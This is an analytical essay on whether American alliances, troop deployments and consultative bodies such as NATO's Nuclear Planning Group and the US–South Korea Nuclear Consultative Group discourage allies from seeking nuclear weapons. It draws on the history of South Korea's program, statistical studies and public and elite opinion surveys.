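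Lanoszka attributes Park's nuclear program mainly to the withdrawal of American troops. North Korea had been dangerous for years, and neither the raid of 1968 nor Vance's refusal had led Park to start a program. The United States then withdrew soldiers but kept the same number of tactical nuclear weapons in the country. But Lanoszka concedes that he has no direct evidence connecting the withdrawal to the program. Nixon was also losing a war in Vietnam and approaching China, North Korea's patron, and both worried Seoul.

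Nixon's decision also showed Park how little influence his consultations with Washington gave him. Because he lost both protection and confidence that he had a say, the timing alone cannot establish which loss drove him to seek nuclear weapons. The loss of the troops seems more important, because Park spent much of 1970 asking for military modernization and firm commitments, and much less time asking to take part in American decisions. Early and honest consultation might have spared him the shock, but it would not have kept the division in Korea unless Nixon had been willing to change his mind.

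The United States had discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons program by the end of 1974. President Ford's administration threatened to block financing for a planned nuclear power plant, Kori 2, and the American ambassador asked a South Korean official whether his country was ready to jeopardize its wider partnership with the United States. Washington also pressed France, Canada and Belgium to withhold help. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Alongside these threats, the administration reassured South Korea about the alliance and avoided troop cuts. It did not offer South Korea a larger consultative role, so such a role cannot explain why the program stopped.

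The problem returned when Jimmy Carter, who had promised to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea, won the presidency in November 1976. That month Park told an adviser to develop the whole nuclear industry "without making much noise." American officials had again barely consulted Seoul about the withdrawal plan. In June 1978 a CIA report described South Korean nuclear researchers who wanted to keep the weapons option open. Carter eventually dropped the plan, but experiments that broke South Korea's inspection agreements continued into the early 1980s. It is unclear how far these experiments were part of an attempt to build a bomb.

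In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a South Korean weapons program by giving the country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was astonished, because South Korea had long been under that umbrella and had American nuclear weapons on its soil. The scientist may have been bargaining, but if he was sincere, nine years of annual meetings had not made clear to everyone who needed to know that South Korea was already covered. Other South Koreans explained that they had relied on the weapons in their country as proof of protection and, now that the weapons might leave, wanted a public statement. A consultative body can easily provide one, and from 1978 the communiqués of the annual meetings mentioned the nuclear umbrella.

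### Troops, threats and the limits of alliances

Lanoszka argues more generally, from these and other cases, that many scholars give American alliances too much credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers small. Of the about thirty countries that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of NATO's fourteen other members had considered them, compared with one of the Warsaw Pact's seven members.

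The United States had many rich, technically advanced and threatened allies, and the Soviet Union controlled its own allies more tightly, so these counts do not mean that American protection encourages proliferation. They do show that a treaty is not enough to prevent it. In Lanoszka's account, allies look for a more tangible commitment, which conventional forces stationed in their country provide. Those forces would fight from the first day of a war, and because they plan and train with the ally's army, they can also discourage the ally from starting one. An ally that expects a large, unilateral withdrawal of these forces becomes much more likely to begin a nuclear program or to hedge.

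Geography affects how much an ally cares about American ground troops. West Germany lay on a land frontier and reacted in the 1950s to reports that those troops might leave. Japan, protected by the sea and by American ships and aircraft, was calmer until China tested a bomb in 1964. Japan then built up nuclear technology that would have let it make a weapon sooner. Australia had an American security pledge but no comparable forces to back it, and tried to acquire nuclear weapons. Norway bordered the Soviet Union yet wanted neither foreign bases nor a bomb, partly because its prime minister sought agreement among the parties at home and good relations with Moscow.

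Lanoszka also argues that preventing a program is easier than stopping one. To stop an ally's program, a patron has to repair the security guarantee whose weakness prompted it, often while the causes of that weakness persist. Threatening to leave can make the ally's fear worse. Economic and technical pressure works better, but only if the ally depends on the patron for money, fuel or equipment and the patron is willing to use that pressure. South Korea was easy to pressure because its program was primitive and most of its parts came from abroad. Taiwan was isolated and dependent too, yet it evaded several American attempts to close its program. Australia stopped when the Labor Party came to power.

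Other scholars think American pressure was more effective. Nicholas Miller argues that after the United States suppressed the South Korean and Taiwanese programs, the threat of sanctions deterred other countries from starting their own. Lanoszka replies that it is unclear how many governments learned this lesson, because Washington applied the pressure quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. Gerzhoy, drawing on the West German case, thinks that threats of abandonment can work where guarantees alone do not. The disagreement matters for consultation because a patron that relies on threats can deliver them privately in meetings, so an ally that holds back after being consulted may be responding to a warning.

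It is also harder to tell when an alliance has prevented a nuclear program than when it has stopped one. Historians can study the contracts, cables and half-built plants from a program that an ally ended, but if an ally never began one, they have little evidence and must guess whether it would have done so without protection. Any comparison between preventing and stopping programs is therefore less certain than the findings on either one. Lanoszka also defines the behavior he studies broadly, including efforts to enrich uranium or extract plutonium without proper safeguards even when no one had decided to build a bomb. This definition captures hedging, which a count of weapons programs would miss, but it also makes alliances look less effective.

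### What the statistical studies found

Historians can follow a few governments closely, while researchers using statistics compare many more. These researchers usually treat each country in each year as one observation and test whether countries with a security guarantee were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

The most favorable result comes from Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). They combined a statistical analysis with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce an ally's inclination to proliferate. The effect appeared at all three stages they examined: exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. Lanoszka uses the same South Korean case to show the limits of alliances. The two readings are compatible, because an ally starting a program when a guarantee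 weakens is some evidence that the guarantee had been restraining it.

In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Dan Reiter examined the parts of a guarantee separately: alliance treaties, foreign nuclear weapons on the ally's soil, and foreign troops there. He found strong evidence that the weapons reduce an ally's motive to proliferate, only very limited evidence that treaties do, and no evidence that troops do. The finding on troops contradicts Lanoszka's main argument, although Lanoszka cites Reiter as having found that troop deployments help.

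They could be reconciled if an unexpected troop cut matters more than the number of troops. South Korea tolerated an uneven American presence for years, then reacted to a sudden change. A study that records only how many soldiers were in a country each year could miss this. South Korea is also a problem for Reiter, because it hosted American nuclear weapons the whole time it was trying to build its own.

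Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, tested whether hosting foreign nuclear weapons makes a country less likely to be attacked. They identified 23 cases in which a nuclear power stationed such weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000, and found no statistically meaningful difference in the risk of attack between hosts and other countries. Having an ally with nuclear weapons did reduce that risk, wherever the weapons were.

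That finding concerns adversaries and doesn't directly show whether hosts wanted a bomb. Foreign weapons could reassure the host without deterring its enemies any further, as Denis Healey's joke about Russians and Europeans suggests. If Reiter's result means that hosting nuclear weapons makes an ally less interested in its own, the ally may be responding to the protection, to its share in control, or to the chance to be heard as a host.

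Narang (2014), in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, a draft presented at Stanford, looked at how alliances were designed. The data cover 2,245 observations of 64 countries that had a defense pact with a nuclear power at some point between 1950 and 2001. Narang measured how precisely each treaty defined its obligations, whether it also included economic cooperation, and how far it created joint military institutions. Countries in more precise and more institutionalized alliances spent less on defense and were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Narang reasons that such arrangements are demanding to set up, so a patron that agrees to them probably means what it promises.

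| Study | What it compared | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleek and Lorber | Countries with and without guarantees | Exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons | Guarantees reduce all three |
| Reiter | Treaties, foreign nuclear weapons and foreign troops | Motive to acquire nuclear weapons | Strong effect of weapons, very limited of treaties, none of troops |
| Narang | More and less elaborate pacts with a nuclear power | Defense spending and pursuit of nuclear weapons | Both lower in precise, institutionalized alliances |
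| Fuhrmann and Sechser | Countries with and without foreign nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally | Attack on the country | No effect of deployments, strong effect of alliances |

Findings in the wider literature are more mixed. Narang's review includes two studies in which a pact with a nuclear power made countries less likely to acquire nuclear weapons but had no clear effect on whether they pursued them. In two others, countries with such pacts were more likely to start a program or acquire a weapon. Most estimates suggest that pacts encourage restraint, but many have margins of error wide enough to include no effect. Even if pacts help on average, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

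### Why the numbers are hard to trust

The selection problem affects guarantees as well as consultation, and it may help explain the contradictory results. Patrons tend to protect countries in danger, and those countries also have the most reason to want a bomb. The invented numbers below show how much this can distort a comparison. In them, a guarantee halves the chance that a country starts a program, whether or not it faces a serious threat.

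| | With a guarantee | Without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened countries | 30 of 300 start (10%) | 20 of 100 start (20%) |
| Safe countries | 1 of 100 starts (1%) | 10 of 500 start (2%) |
| All countries | 31 of 400 start (7.75%) | 30 of 600 start (5%) |

Researchers need to compare threatened countries with other threatened countries, because the bottom row alone makes it look as if guarantees make proliferation more likely. They try to do this by including measures of threat in their models. But they have to infer the threat from factors like rivalries and past wars, which may not match what a frightened government believed at the time.

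The bias can also be in the opposite direction, since a patron may protect only allies that agree not to build nuclear weapons. Reiter points out that some threatened states refuse to host a patron's nuclear weapons because they fear entrapment. Hosts and non-hosts may therefore have differed before any weapons were deployed. If Phillips is right, an ally's nuclear program can also change the patron's guarantee.

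Another problem is that a yes-or-no measure of alliance rarely changes. The United States signed its defense treaty with South Korea in 1953 and never left it. A dataset that records only the treaty therefore shows the same guarantee in 1965, when South Korea had no weapons program, and in 1972, when it had one. It omits the events that probably mattered, such as Nixon's order to withdraw a division.

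Disagreement over dates also weakens the evidence. A widely used list of weapons programs dates South Korea's activity from 1959 to 1978. Lanoszka reprints the list with a warning that some dates are debatable, and his own account puts the first feasibility studies in 1970. If the program began in 1959, it predated both the troop withdrawal and the annual consultations, so neither could have affected its start. Narang's introduction, by contrast, counts South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that did not pursue nuclear weapons.

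There are also very few cases. The list contains only six formal treaty allies of the United States with weapons activity: Britain, France, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and Argentina. Nearly all of the thousands of observations record a year in which a country had no weapons activity, so reclassifying one or two countries could alter the result.

### No study measures voice

None of these studies separates consultation rights from the guarantee that comes with them. Narang comes closest, scoring alliances from 0 to 2 on their military institutions. An alliance gets a 1 for regular peacetime contacts between military staffs, training exchanges, transfers of military technology or agreed troop contributions. It gets a 2 for an integrated command, joint planning, stationed troops or the use of bases. An ally whose officers only meet regularly with its patron's can therefore get the same score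 as one that receives military technology, and an ally that takes part in joint planning can get the same score as one that only hosts a base.

NATO had an integrated command long before the Nuclear Planning Group was founded in 1966, so it already qualified for the top score on this scale, and the group's founding would not have changed its score. The finding that institutionalized alliances restrain their members therefore gives some encouragement to those who favor consultative bodies, but the troops and bases could just as well explain the restraint.

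Frühling and O'Neil (2017) observe that American alliances in Europe and Northeast Asia now all involve some institutional cooperation on nuclear weapons, from consultative forums in Asia to joint policy and warhead sharing in NATO. A researcher could build a better measure by recording when each ally got each kind of role and what happened to its nuclear activities afterward.

Even then, we would learn little from NATO about weapons programs. The only members on the list are Britain and France, and it dates the start of their activities to 1945 and 1946, before NATO existed. No other member started a weapons program in the seventeen years before the planning group, so the group could not have lowered the rate, and none has started one since. The group might have had some effect on hedging, but West Germany and Italy began operating plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium in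 1964 and 1966, and both kept them running for decades after they joined the group. Such plants also have civilian uses, so this does not prove that either country was hedging.

The group also appeared shortly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every member signed, and by the mid-1970s the United States was pressing allies and suppliers much harder. It would be hard to separate the group's effect from the treaty's in a statistical model, so the absence of a measured effect is not evidence that voice is useless. Claims about voice therefore have to rest on the histories of particular allies, which offer little support.

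### The debate over friendly proliferation

The second Trump administration has created something closer to a test by weakening allies' trust in the United States while most of the consultative bodies remain in place. *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) lists six friendly countries with at least some public debate about nuclear weapons: Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. Such talk used to be seen as anxiety or bargaining, but Dalton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, thinks it is now common enough to take seriously.

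Some analysts in Washington and allied capitals would welcome a few more allies with nuclear weapons. They argue that these allies could defend themselves, make deterrence more credible, free the United States to concentrate on China, and perhaps let it stay out of smaller regional wars. The idea dates to at least the mid-1960s, when some American officials wanted to make exceptions to nonproliferation for selected allies.

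Dalton rejects this. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, it would still expect American help, and China would still plan to strike American forces. Allies with their own weapons might also take more risks. In 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, had drones flown over Pyongyang to try to provoke a response that would let him declare martial law. This would have been even more dangerous if South Korea had had nuclear weapons. A country can also keep its arsenal after it stops being a friend. The United States tolerated Pakistan's program in the 1980s because it wanted help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistan later became a source of nuclear technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya.

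An ally that sought nuclear weapons would face large risks of its own. It would be vulnerable for years, from when others first suspected a program until it had perhaps a hundred weapons that could survive an attack. Meanwhile, its enemies might bomb or sabotage its facilities, and China could punish it economically, as it has punished South Korea and Japan over lesser disputes. A democratic government would probably have to win an election on the issue. The ally would also need strong conventional forces, because nuclear weapons do little to deter small attacks. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, warned in January 2026 that Europeans who wanted to defend themselves without the United States would need to spend 10 percent of GDP on defense instead of the 5 percent they had agreed to.

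These costs make continued restraint difficult to interpret. When Dalton wrote in March 2026, the six countries were debating nuclear weapons, which is a long way from building them. Their caution could come from their remaining trust in the United States, fear of a preventive attack, the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the price. Consultation is another possible reason, but nothing in the debate singles it out. Consultation has not prevented the debate in five of the six countries. Germany, Poland and Sweden sit in the Nuclear Planning Group, and Japan and South Korea have consultative forums with Washington. Only Ukraine has no such arrangement.

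During Trump's first term, the EastWest Institute's *False Alarm?* judged proliferation among allies unlikely so long as American guarantees kept strong military foundations, citing the 28,500 American military personnel in South Korea and a steady presence in Japan. The 2026 National Defense Strategy, however, keeps the nuclear guarantee for Europe but expects allies to take responsibility for conventional defense, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). Nixon offered South Korea much the same combination in 1970. If troops matter as much as Lanoszka believes, large withdrawals should lead some European allies to hedge or go further, whatever happens in NATO's committees. If Reiter is right, the American bombs in Europe should matter more than the troops.

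Washington may also have less power to stop an ally this time. Dalton suspects that allies have already allowed for the possibility that the United States will abandon them, so a threat to leave would have little effect. He recommends that the two sides spell out the bargain, in which allies promise not to build their own programs in return for security guarantees and economic cooperation.

South Korea shows how hard it can be to win domestic support for trading nuclear restraint for a consultative voice. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, President Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States agreed to create a group to consult South Korea on nuclear planning. Conservative media in Seoul accused him of throwing away the country's right to protect itself.

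## What surveys show about consultation and support for an own bomb

The Washington Declaration, which gave South Korea's government a new consultative body, is the nearest modern test of whether consultation dissuades an ally, because pollsters were already asking South Koreans whether they wanted a bomb. In one series of polls, support fell by 11 points after the declaration but had fully recovered a year later, even though the consultation continued. Foreign policy experts were much less supportive of a bomb than the public, but some evidence suggests they had also opposed one before the declaration.

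### What the declaration gave South Korea

Presidents Joe Biden and Yoon Suk-yeol announced the declaration on April 26, 2023. It set up the Nuclear Consultative Group, in which American and South Korean officials discuss nuclear planning and the threat from North Korea. The United States also promised more frequent visits by forces that can carry nuclear weapons, starting with a ballistic missile submarine. South Korea renewed its non-nuclear pledge and declared its "full confidence" in American protection.

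The group gives South Korea no control over American weapons. Biden said at the time that he kept "sole authority" to use them. But Yoon's deputy national security adviser, Kim Tae-hyo, claimed that South Koreans would feel they were sharing nuclear weapons with the United States, and a White House official, Edgard Kagan, quickly denied it. Alexander Hynd and Max Broad, who describe the exchange in a chapter of York (2025), *The US and Its Indo-Pacific Allies*, want Washington to explain publicly how the group differs from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. One difference is that some NATO members host American bombs and can refuse to fly them. The United States withdrew its last nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, so Seoul has nothing comparable to withhold.

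South Korea may have won the group by hinting at a bomb. On January 11, 2023, Yoon said that if the North Korean threat grew, his country might bring in American tactical weapons or "build them on our own." According to a US indictment of an alleged South Korean agent, the agent's government contact had said the day before that Seoul wanted "a nuclear consultation group with the US." South Korea got the group fifteen weeks after Yoon's remark. Hynd and Broad think Yoon may have been bargaining, though they also cite a South Korean official who said the Americans came up with the idea of a separate declaration. If Yoon was bargaining, he may never have meant to build a bomb, so getting the group may not have changed his plans.

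The group has continued since both presidents who created it left office. It held its sixth meeting in Seoul on June 11, 2026, as North Korea was expanding its weapons program, according to AsiaOne's *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026). A South Korean deputy defense minister and an American deputy assistant secretary led the talks and agreed to continue the group's work, according to Prokerala's *South Korea, US reaffirm goal of North Korea denuclearisation* (2026). Their joint statement again called for North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. The previous year's statement was the first not to mention North Korea, according to ABC Color's *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización norcoreana a un informe nuclear clave* (2026). The two governments planned more talks on nuclear deterrence for the week of December 7, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea,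 US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026).

Consultation has not ended South Korea's interest in nuclear technology. In September 2026 its vice foreign minister and a visiting American think tank discussed plans for nuclear-powered submarines and changes to the civilian nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Vice FM meets US Stimson Center delegation to discuss alliance* (2026). That agreement restricts uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. A government that wants more freedom to do either could be keeping open the option of building a bomb, or could simply want fuel for its reactors and submarines.

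### Support before and after the declaration

The East Asia Institute, a think tank in Seoul, asks South Koreans whether their country should have its own nuclear weapons if North Korea keeps its arsenal. In 2022, 69.6 percent said yes. The figure fell to 58.5 percent in 2023, after the declaration, and rose to 71.4 percent in August 2024, according to The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*.

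Another Seoul think tank, the Asan Institute, has asked South Koreans about having their own bomb since 2010. Support in its polls moved much less in 2023, then reached a record 76.2 percent in March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. In the same poll, 74.2 percent expected the American commitment to South Korea to weaken. *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma* (Sukin and Seo 2024) gives a third figure, from a June 2023 survey of five countries.

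| Date | Survey | South Koreans in favor of an own bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | East Asia Institute | 69.6% |
| 2022 | Asan Institute | 70.2% |
| 2023, apparently March | Asan Institute | 66.7% |
| April 2023 | Washington Declaration | |
| June 2023 | Sukin and Seo | 69% |
| August 2023 | East Asia Institute | 58.5% |
| 2024 | Asan Institute | 70.9% |
| August 2024 | East Asia Institute | 71.4% |
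| March 2025 | Asan Institute | 76.2% |

Confidence in American protection did not rise either. Peter Lee and Kang Chungku of the Asan Institute wrote in March 2024 that it had fallen since the declaration, citing a December 2023 Chey Institute poll in which it dropped by 6 points to 39.3 percent. Asan's surveys asked whether the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea even at risk to itself. The share who thought it would rose from 43.1 percent in 2022 to 45.6 percent in March 2023, but the second survey came too early to show any effect of the declaration.

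In the East Asia Institute's 2023 poll, 57.6 percent of respondents called the declaration Yoon had brought home an adequate response to the North Korean threat and to South Korea's security concerns. A year later, only 41.2 percent said they trusted the American umbrella to counter the North Korean threat. The Korea Daily presents the two figures as a marked shift, but the questions differed, so the figures do not show how much trust fell.

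### Why the dip and rebound prove little

The 11-point fall in the East Asia Institute's series is probably too large to be due to chance. With about a thousand people in each poll, sampling error alone would rarely produce a change of more than 4 points. The declaration is an obvious candidate for what seems to have lowered support between 2022 and the summer of 2023.

But the declaration came with much more than consultation. South Koreans also heard their president and Biden renew the American guarantee at a summit, and then saw American forces arrive. Lee and Kang count nine deployments of American strategic forces to the peninsula between the declaration and March 2024, compared with one in all of 2022. One of the nine was the first visit by a ballistic missile submarine in forty years. Such a visit is more visible than a meeting of officials, and we cannot tell from a poll taken afterwards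 which of the two reassured people.

The other surveys also make the dip less convincing. The small fall in Asan's polling, from 70.2 to 66.7 percent, seems to have come before the declaration. Sukin and Seo found 69 percent in favor two months after it, about the same as in polls from the year before. Their figure differs from the East Asia Institute's, from the same summer, by nearly as much as the dip.

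Differences in method could explain part of that gap. *Preventive Nuclearization* (Kim and Jeong, 2025) reports that in the East Asia Institute's 2023 data, 590 of the 1,008 respondents supported a bomb, 344 opposed it and 74 did not know. Leaving out the undecided raises support from 58.5 to 63 percent. Asan's figures for and against add up to 100 percent, so its polls apparently leave out undecided respondents. A change in how many people decline to answer could also make support dip in one pollster's series but not in another's.

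The rebound in support is also hard to interpret. The consultation continued in 2024, so the rebound counts against a lasting effect. But North Korea had meanwhile moved closer to Russia, and Trump was running for president again, so support might have risen even further without the group. Nobody can tell, because no comparable country faced the same events without a declaration.

Hynd and Broad find that the two governments largely kept their promises to consult, deploy forces and hold exercises. But they conclude that the declaration did little to change how South Koreans see the guarantee and has not done enough to restrain the country's nuclear ambitions. They blame the substance of the agreement, poor explanation of what it promised and doubts about how long it would last. The Asan Institute also sees no discernible effect on the public, though it says the group may have reassured experts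 and policymakers.

### Trusting the patron and still wanting a bomb

Consultation is supposed to reduce an ally's demand for a bomb by making it more confident in its patron. This works only if confident people want a bomb less. In 2023, nine in ten of Kim and Jeong's respondents expected the United States to respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack. About a third expected it to use nuclear weapons, but they were no less likely than others to support a South Korean bomb. Kim and Jeong also considered what people thought of the declaration, and concluded that opinions of the guarantee did not affect support for a bomb in the way alliance theories predict.

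They attribute this to worry about the future. A third of respondents agreed that the alliance was losing significance as the United States declined relative to China. Agreeing raised the predicted chance of supporting a bomb by about 9 points. People who expected tension on the Korean peninsula to last or get worse over the next ten years were also more likely to support one.

Kim and Jeong compare this to the reasoning behind preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Even a minimal South Korean arsenal would take two or three years to build. An ally that waits until its patron leaves would be unprotected during those years, so it may prefer to start while the patron is still there.

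If this is right, a consultative group is poorly suited to the problem. American officials can explain their current plans to their South Korean counterparts, but they cannot promise what a later president will do. But the evidence is correlations from one survey, and people who already want a bomb may be quicker to agree that the alliance is in decline.

### How firm the support is

Support for a bomb falls when pollsters mention the drawbacks. The Asan Institute's 2025 survey asked people whether they would still want one under three conditions.

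| Condition | Support for an own bomb |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 76.2% |
| International sanctions | 68.1% |
| Withdrawal of American forces from South Korea | 59.2% |
| Building weapons and waste facilities, and testing weapons | 57.2% |

A Seoul National University survey included a specific loss, unlike the sanctions question. Researchers asked 1,785 people to imagine losing a quarter of their income, an amount based on Pakistan's experience. The Korea Daily reports that support for a bomb was 57.8 percent if the loss lasted six months, 47.7 percent if it lasted more than six years, and 37 percent if it was permanent.

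Mentioning sanctions lowered support by only 8 points, but some other effects were larger than the 11-point dip in 2023. The prospect of losing American troops lowered support by 17 points in Asan's survey, and in the university's survey support was 21 points lower for a permanent loss than for a six-month one. Economic costs and American protection seem to matter to South Koreans at least as much as anything in the declaration, although answers to hypothetical questions cannot be compared directly with a change in opinion over time.

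Many South Koreans also hold views that are hard to reconcile. Lee and Kang report that 68.2 percent agreed in 2023 that their country should abide by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to build a bomb. About two-thirds wanted a bomb in Asan's poll that year, so at least a third of the public must have held both views. Lee and Kang suspect that people who say they want a bomb mostly want more protection than they have, and that support might fall if South Korea hosted American nuclear weapons, as Germany and Italy do.

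In surveys taken after Russia invaded Ukraine, 45 percent of Italians and 41 percent of Germans had confidence in the American nuclear umbrella, compared with 31 percent of people in Spain, which, unlike Italy and Germany, hosts no American nuclear weapons. All three countries have a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. If hosting the weapons explains the difference, a seat alone reassures the public less than a seat combined with weapons. But the countries also differ in how near they are to Russia and how much they fear it, and three countries are too few to separate these causes.

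Another part of the bomb's appeal is the status of a nuclear-armed state, which a seat on a consultative group cannot give South Korea. In the Seoul National University survey, the most popular argument for a bomb was that South Korea would join the club of nuclear-armed states. 61.8 percent of respondents found this a good reason, while 52.6 percent supported a bomb for countering North Korea independently.

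### When a credible guarantee backfires

Some people want their country to have a nuclear bomb because they think the ally protecting them is too ready to use nuclear weapons. Lauren Sukin first tested this idea with a survey experiment in South Korea, published in 2020. South Koreans supported a bomb more when the American nuclear guarantee appeared more credible. Kim and Jeong object that the sample contained few older people, although those aged 60 and over made up more than a quarter of the population in 2023. Sukin had found no sign that age changed the result, but the test was weak because there were so few older respondents.

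Sukin repeated the experiment in Britain in the spring of 2021 with 1,233 people. They imagined that Russia had attacked a NATO country and read what British military officials expected the United States to do. The story had eight versions, assigned at random, which differed in whether Russia had used nuclear weapons, whether the American response would be nuclear or conventional, and whether that response was very likely or very unlikely. A control group read about the Russian threat but not about the American guarantee. Everyone then said whether they approved of further investment in Britain's nuclear weapons.

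Approval of spending more was slightly higher among people told that an American nuclear response was likely (36 percent) than among those told that it was unlikely (33 percent) or those told to expect a conventional response (30 percent). If American protection could replace British weapons, the first group should have been the least interested in spending more.

The differences are small, and the main effect was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. People who read about a strong nuclear guarantee gave almost the same answers as people who read about a weak conventional one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that guarantees fail to lower demand than that they raise it. Britain also already had nuclear weapons, and approving of more spending on them is a much smaller step than starting a program.

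Other answers help explain why a stronger guarantee failed to reassure people. About half of the respondents trusted the United States with nuclear weapons only a little or not at all, and only 15 percent thought American and British goals were very well aligned. A promise to act quickly could add to these people's worries, and consultation might reassure them more.

South Koreans have had the same worry. In 2017, when Trump was threatening North Korea, President Moon Jae-in publicly warned against an American strike. A team of South Korean researchers later tested how much it matters whether the United States acts alone, combining war-game scenarios with two survey experiments. In the first, people judged a proposed American strike on North Korea. The researchers varied who made the decisions, which weapons the attackers would use and the likely death toll. In the second, people learned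 how a strike had turned out.

Approval fell substantially when the United States acted alone. On average, 77.5 percent of respondents called it a credible ally after a joint strike, compared with 34 percent after a unilateral one. Even successful unilateral strikes damaged respondents' view of the alliance.

This is some of the clearest evidence that South Koreans care about having a part in American decisions. But a joint strike gives South Korea a role in the operation, which is much more than a right to be heard. The experiment also measured approval of the strike and trust in the United States, not support for a South Korean bomb. Kim and Jeong's results give reason not to assume that more trust would mean less support for one.

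### Which reassurances people prefer

In an online survey in June 2023, Sukin and Seo asked people in Australia, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan what the United States should do. Each sample had between 810 and 1,242 respondents. In all five places, the most popular of five proposals was more US communication with the respondents' own government about planning for nuclear threats.

| Share who want the United States to ... | South Korea | Japan | Australia | Taiwan | Indonesia |
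|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| communicate more about nuclear planning | 61% | 48% | 58% | 58% | 57% |
| set safeguards that limit its use of nuclear weapons | 40% | 28% | 57% | 43% | 54% |
| promise to use them only after a nuclear attack | 45% | 36% | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| reduce its nuclear arsenal | 22% | 31% | 28% | 27% | 38% |
| reduce its military presence in Asia | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 40% |

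The alternatives to communication were weak. Two would have reduced American forces, two would have limited when the United States could use nuclear weapons, and none offered more troops or a firmer treaty. Sukin and Seo asked separately about stationing American nuclear weapons in Asia, which 40 percent of South Koreans supported. But in Asan's 2025 survey, 66.3 percent supported bringing them back to South Korea itself.

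Communication may be popular because it appeals to people with opposite fears. A government that is consulted can press for restraint or for firmness. In South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia, more people expected the United States to answer a nuclear attack on their country with nuclear weapons than wanted it to. In Australia, 61 percent were confident of such a response, but only 49 percent would want it. In Japan, more people wanted retaliation than expected it. Safeguards on American weapons help only people who fear escalation, and just 28 percent of Japanese respondents wanted them.

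But many people who wanted to be consulted also wanted a bomb. In South Korea, 61 percent favored more communication and 69 percent favored a South Korean bomb, so at least 30 percent favored both. Most of them probably knew that a bomb would have drawbacks, since 56 percent of South Koreans expected American sanctions if their country built one. Support for more communication was lower in Japan, and support for a bomb was much lower.

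Allies with the same formal rights can also want different things from those rights. *NATO's Nuclear Types*, based on a survey in ten NATO countries during the war in Ukraine, found that countries differed strongly in how people wanted to manage their dependence on a nuclear patron. The options ranged from hedging between the patron and its adversary to acquiring independent capabilities to influence the patron.

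None of these surveys used a more direct test of consultation, in which researchers would tell one random group of people that their government has a seat in nuclear planning, tell another that it has none, and ask both whether they want their country to have its own bomb.

### The public and the experts

South Korea's foreign policy elite is much more cautious than its public about building a bomb. In early 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sent a questionnaire to more than 1,000 South Korean officials, legislators, academics, business leaders and think-tank experts. Only 34 percent of those who answered wanted a South Korean bomb, while 53 percent opposed it and 13 percent were uncertain, according to *Breaking Bad* (Cha, 2026). The opponents worried most about international condemnation, sanctions and harm to the country's reputation, and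 less about damage to the American alliance.

The survey's timing, less than a year after the declaration, is not evidence that the declaration caused the result. A survey of South Korean international relations scholars, released a month before the declaration, had already found 62 percent against a bomb. The two surveys reached different people, so they cannot show whether opinion changed in between, but they suggest that many experts already opposed a bomb before South Korea got its seat.

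By contrast, Sukin and Seo found that South Korean respondents who had worked in law, politics, national security or international organizations were more likely than others to support a bomb. This group is much broader than the one Cha describes, and an online survey reaches few cabinet ministers. Still, the finding suggests that the gap between public and elite opinion depends a good deal on how the elite is defined.

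Scholars disagree about whether elite or public opinion matters more. Cha argues that elites are the better guide to policy because they control resources, advise on or make decisions, and shape how the country talks about security. Sukin cites research that found public opinion influenced nuclear policy, including through elections and protests.

South Korea's record favors Cha. Support for a bomb has never fallen below 54.8 percent in Asan's polls since 2010, yet no government in that time has announced a weapons program. Public opinion may still have helped Yoon in early 2023, because a hint that South Korea might build a bomb is more believable when most voters want one. Polls may therefore be a better guide to what a South Korean government demands from Washington than to whether it builds a bomb.

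Much of the elite opposition is also conditional. Of the opponents in Cha's survey, 51 percent said they would support a bomb if the United States proved unreliable, for example by withdrawing its ground troops. If they did, and nobody else changed sides, elite support would rise from 34 to about 61 percent, and this could happen even if the Nuclear Consultative Group continued to meet.

Blankenship studied the same possibility in Europe by surveying foreign policy elites in sixteen NATO countries, according to the University of Oslo. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and think-tank experts rated their support for a national bomb on a scale from 1 to 5, then rated it again after each of four imagined events, presented in random order.

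| Scenario | Average support for an own bomb |
|---|---|
| No scenario | 1.9 |
| The country doubles its defense spending over five years | 2.06 |
| The United States will defend the country only if it spends more | 2.18 |
| The United States refuses to defend the country or withdraws its troops | 2.35 |

Support rose most when the United States left regardless of what the ally did, and less when the ally could keep its protection by spending more. Nearly half of the respondents named the American alliance as the most important reason their government was not seeking a bomb. All sixteen countries belong to the Nuclear Planning Group, so the survey could not compare elites whose governments have a seat with those whose governments do not. Its results still suggest that a seat does not fully offset the effects of losing a guarantee.

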